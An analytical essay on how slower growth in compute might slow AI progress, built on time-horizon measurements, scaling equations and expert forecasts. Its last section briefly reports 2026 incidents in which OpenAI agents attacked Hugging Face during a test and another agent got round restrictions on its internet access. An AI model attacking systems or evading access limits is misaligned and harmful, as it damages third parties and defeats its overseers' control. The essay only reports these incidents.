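The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so the ratio between their growth rates was also roughly constant. If that ratio stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. On the logarithmic scale used here, 2× a year is half as fast as 4× a year, because compute that doubles every year takes two years to grow fourfold. A fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year would therefore lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

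Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With compute growing 4× a year, these numbers give

```
4^(0.454 × 1.95) ≈ 3.4× a year, or a doubling every 6.8 months
```

This is close to the seven months METR measured. Slightly more than half of the growth comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest comes from better methods, which in this model also depend on compute.

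The table applies the rule to several growth rates, assuming that compute growth of 4× a year corresponds to a seven-month doubling time and, for examples about the whole world's chips, that a lab's compute grows at the same rate as the world's.

| Yearly growth of compute | Example | Doubling time of the horizon | Time until tasks are ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
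| 2.5× | Recent growth in sales of new AI chips | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 2.2× | Capital expenditure grows 70% a year | 12 months | 3.4 years |
| 2× | Half the logarithmic rate of the first row | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| 1.8× | First year after chip spending stops rising | 17 months | 4.6 years |
| 1.4× | First year after chip spending halves | 29 months | 8.0 years |

Adding human researchers to the second equation changes these results only a little. In that version, labour has a weight of about two thirds in research and compute one third:

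```
growth of Y = 0.454 × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of labour)
```

If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth rate of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Compute still matters most because it appears twice in the formula, once for training and once for experiments. Research labour would have to grow about 6.7× a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year. No company can hire that fast for long, but it might be able to increase the number of AI agents that fast. The extra agents would help less than the formula implies if labour and compute are complements.

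### How good is the evidence?

The steady trends up to 2025 are weak evidence by themselves, because OpenAI's spending, staff and electricity use also grew each year, and a similar chart could make any of them look like the cause of longer time horizons. The compute series is also rough. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed it from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converted dollars into operations by guessing which chips the company used, what they cost and how well it used them.

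A better test compares models that differ in compute but share the same methods. If γ is constant, plotting their horizons against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with the same slope for each family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks and estimated the horizons of the Qwen models from their scores on other tests.

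A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and test its own starting level. The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same text, so the models grew while the data did not. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla loss formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. With these adjusted figures, the single slope explained 94.9% of the variation.

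The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but only two families of models, both well behind the present frontier. The direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The test also concerns only the first equation. It shows that more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same, but it doesn't show that slower growth in experimental compute would slow the discovery of better methods. The case for that half of the rule rests on theory and the estimates of λ/β.

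The estimate of γ also implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, but with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. The slope is too uncertain to support precise forecasts.

### A forecast with a slowdown in 2028

To forecast the effect of a real slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. After 2030, it keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

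Under this plan, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay would be only two years for one-week tasks, but seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

A slowdown causes longer delays for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the growth is still to come when it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months when the 50% horizon is one working week and the 80% horizon is one working day. Reaching a horizon of one working month then takes about two more doublings at 50% reliability and about 4.4 at 80%. Each doubling takes seven months longer than before, so the delays are about 14 months and 31 months.

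The 80% forecast matters more for a company that wants to hand over whole jobs to AI. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by Wiblin, reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds at about a third of tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds.

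The delays would be longer if γ falls as compute grows. A version of the model that allows for this fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and in it one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. This version relies on a flattening that may disappear with better data, but the flattening suggests that assuming strict proportionality could understate the effect of a slowdown.

### What has happened since the forecast

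OpenAI's plans have grown since then. The Information's headline put the company's computing costs at $350 billion. OpenAI now has plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for more than 25 GW of equipment. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, that equipment would cost over $210 billion a year to own and run. OpenAI may not take all of it, but if its compute keeps growing quickly for longer, the slowdown will start later. If the slowdown doubles the time compute takes to double, each year of delay in its start brings every later milestone forward by a year.

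Time horizons have also lengthened faster than the model predicted. Wiblin said in July 2026 that the best AI models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. If their 50% horizon was 16 hours, it had to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. Even at 14 months per doubling, AI models would reach a one-month horizon by mid-2030, three years before the forecast date. At the earlier rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in mid-2028, when the projected slowdown would have barely begun.

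Compute did not grow fast enough to explain this under the proportional rule.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | doubled every 7 months until mid-2024 | doubles every 4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 8 points a year until April 2024 | about 15 points a year |
| Capacity of new AI chips | grew about 6× in 2023 | has grown 2.5× a year since 2024 |
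| OpenAI's computing power | no comparable figure | about 4× in both 2024 and 2025 |

The index figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which advises caution about estimates for models from before 2023. If compute growing 4× a year gives a seven-month doubling time, a four-month doubling time needs compute to grow by 4^(7/4), or about 11×, a year. Estimates of the acceleration vary. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024, but even that would need compute to grow 7× a year.

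### Why did progress speed up?

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a new set of tasks, which lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore became 2.4 to 3.6 times as large, depending on the version of GPT-4, although the models were the same. The new doubling time was still within the margin of error of the old one.

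Growth in world chip sales also doesn't show how fast a single lab's compute grew. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a rising share of the world's chips, so their compute growth did not slow after 2023. Chips sold in the 2023 boom also took time to install and use, so some of their effect would have appeared only in the models of 2024 and 2025. These reasons explain why progress did not slow, but not an acceleration.

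A lab can speed up progress for a while by giving final training runs a larger share of its research compute. Suppose this share rises from 10% to 20% in a year when total research compute grows fourfold. Training compute then grows 8× and experimental compute about 3.6×. With the values above for γ and λ/β, the horizon doubles in 5.8 months, instead of 7 with fixed shares. The lab would have to raise the share again the next year to keep up that pace.

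Reinforcement learning better explains when progress sped up and which kinds of task improved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, around the time labs began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs had not focused their training on such restricted conditions. METR's tasks, by contrast, are mostly software problems whose results a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on problems of that kind.

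If this explanation is right, part of the speed-up is temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Popst suggested that labs were scaling up costly methods from very low starting points. He also noted that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so AI-led research cannot have started the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about 10× a year, up from 3× before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute.

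Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that the cost of a successful AI attempt at METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the cost of human work. If labs had lengthened horizons mainly by letting models reason for longer on each task, that percentage would have risen. Developers could still let a model think about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person, but they could make that increase only once, and the gain might be small.

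Larger models can also cause sudden jumps in capability. Wiblin attributes the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos to a new and much larger pre-trained model, reportedly with about five times as many parameters as the previous Opus generation. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos made about six months of progress in three. Progress then seemed to return to its old pace, but the evidence for this was a single later model. METR's autumn assessment covered more models and found an acceleration since October 2025 that training compute could not explain. AI-assisted research may therefore have contributed to the most recent gains, though it came too late to explain those of 2024.

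### Tests near their limits

The newest time horizons cannot settle the question. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks are no longer hard enough. A slowdown or a further acceleration in 2026 could therefore have gone unnoticed.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's model can complete tasks of roughly 15 to 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. The plausible range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solves nearly everything in the test. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's result suggests that recent progress has involved more than letting models write longer chains of thought, although reinforcement learning may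 also improve what a model can do without them.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still have room to rise and have risen more steadily. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has followed a straight line since September 2024. This fits the proportional rule, since OpenAI's computing power also grew at a steady rate in 2024 and 2025. The rule does not explain the change of pace in 2024, which came without a matching jump in compute growth. It may therefore describe progress well while labs use the same general approach, but not when they adopt a major new method.

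This suggests that a forecast of AI progress during a compute slowdown should have a wide margin of error. If no new method appears, the rule is a reasonable starting point. If one does, labs may make unusually fast progress for several years, even as their compute grows more slowly, by scaling the method up from a small share of their budget.

### Slower, faster or on trend

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or stop because of shortages of data, energy or other inputs, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

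Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow, mainly because he thinks labs are using up gains they cannot repeat. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted little slowing in 2026 but an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He thought labs could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. New chips and more spending on reasoning would also support progress in the meantime. The steady index in 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast but does not yet test it. He acknowledged that a new way of using compute could prove him wrong.

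In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord also expects compute itself to grow more slowly, because labs cannot keep raising their spending or taking chips from other uses indefinitely. Wiblin agrees that growth in training compute will probably have to slow by about 2030, and reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much more weight to automated research. According to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, its best-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all mental work. But he puts only a 27% chance on this happening by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval extends past 2050. Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world and would double the speed of scientific progress. The two medians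 are for somewhat different events, and the two men's ranges overlap for decades.

A slowdown in compute matters less if AI systems do much of the research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model around an AI Futures scenario in which progress from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months:

```
speed of progress = productivity of research × (research compute)^0.5
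```

In this model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of AI progress, but research productivity rises tenfold over the period as AI improves. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months (4× a year). Solving the same equations with slower growth gives the following results.

| Growth of computing power | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| 4× a year | 18 months |
| 2× a year | 22 months |
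| none | 32 months |

A fall from 4× to 2× lengthens the period by only a quarter, whereas the proportional rule would double it. The difference comes mostly from the assumption about research productivity, which Gan chose to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate from data. Whitfill and colleagues leave out any feedback from AI to research productivity. Evidence on how much AI systems speed up research when chips are scarce would do more to settle this disagreement than another year of compute figures.

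In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI assumed as its baseline that present trends would continue. It expected training compute to keep growing 4× to 5× a year, so that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. It expected the total capacity of AI chips to grow only 2.3× a year, but thought the compute used in training runs could grow faster because one run used only about 2.5% of that capacity. The forecast depends on investors continuing to pay, which Epoch AI argued they would do if AI could automate valuable work. It also assumes that more compute will keep improving performance on tests where models have already begun to make progress. Epoch AI did not claim that this would produce general intelligence by 2030, since some important abilities may not improve with scale at all.

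In an essay on lead times for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho expected OpenAI to reach a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035, instead of 2030 as the trend implies. Starting from $15 billion in mid-2025, that means average growth of about 1.5× a year instead of 2.2×. Under the proportional rule, horizons would grow only about half as fast, and a doubling that took seven months would take about 13.

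All these forecasts also depend on how progress is measured. Time horizons are measured on well-defined tasks with clear results, and Wiblin notes that models remain much worse at open-ended work such as running a shop. He knows of no test that shows whether this gap is shrinking. More compute could keep lengthening time horizons while progress on open-ended work stays slow, or slower growth in compute could matter little for abilities that mainly need a different kind of training.

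### Why progress would fade gradually

If chip deliveries suddenly stopped, AI progress would not stop at once, because labs could keep using the chips they had. Wiblin reports that many AI chips are running at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture, and that the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Labs would also release models already in training months later, so new models would reflect the earlier, faster growth for a while.

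In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers could run as many experiments as before, but each percentage gain in efficiency would take more of them. Suppose that compute had been growing 4× a year until then, that λ/β is 0.95 and that β is 1 (a value invented for this example). Efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth shrinks.

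| Year after compute stops growing | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 3.7× | 3.4× |
| 1 | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 3 | 1.4× | 1.1× |

The horizon immediately grows more slowly because the largest training run stops getting larger. The contribution from better methods fades over several years. A real slowdown would probably be gentler, since chipmakers would keep delivering new chips even if sales stopped rising.

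### Pauses that labs chose

Security incidents, not shortages, caused some of the interruptions in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Axios reported in August. In September, OpenAI paused more training after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access. A gap in releases after such pauses is not evidence that the company lacked chips, power or money.

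A deliberate pause also affects later progress differently from a chip shortage, because a lab can keep installing chips while it trains nothing new. In Gan's model, a lab that pauses capability research for six months at the start of the 18-month period returns with twice the computing power. It then needs 14.4 months to complete the period's research, so the pause delays the end by about 2.4 months. This holds only if the lab keeps buying hardware during the pause, and a long interruption might make investors less willing to pay for it. In a chip shortage, the lab keeps training but has less computing power at every later date than it would otherwise have had.
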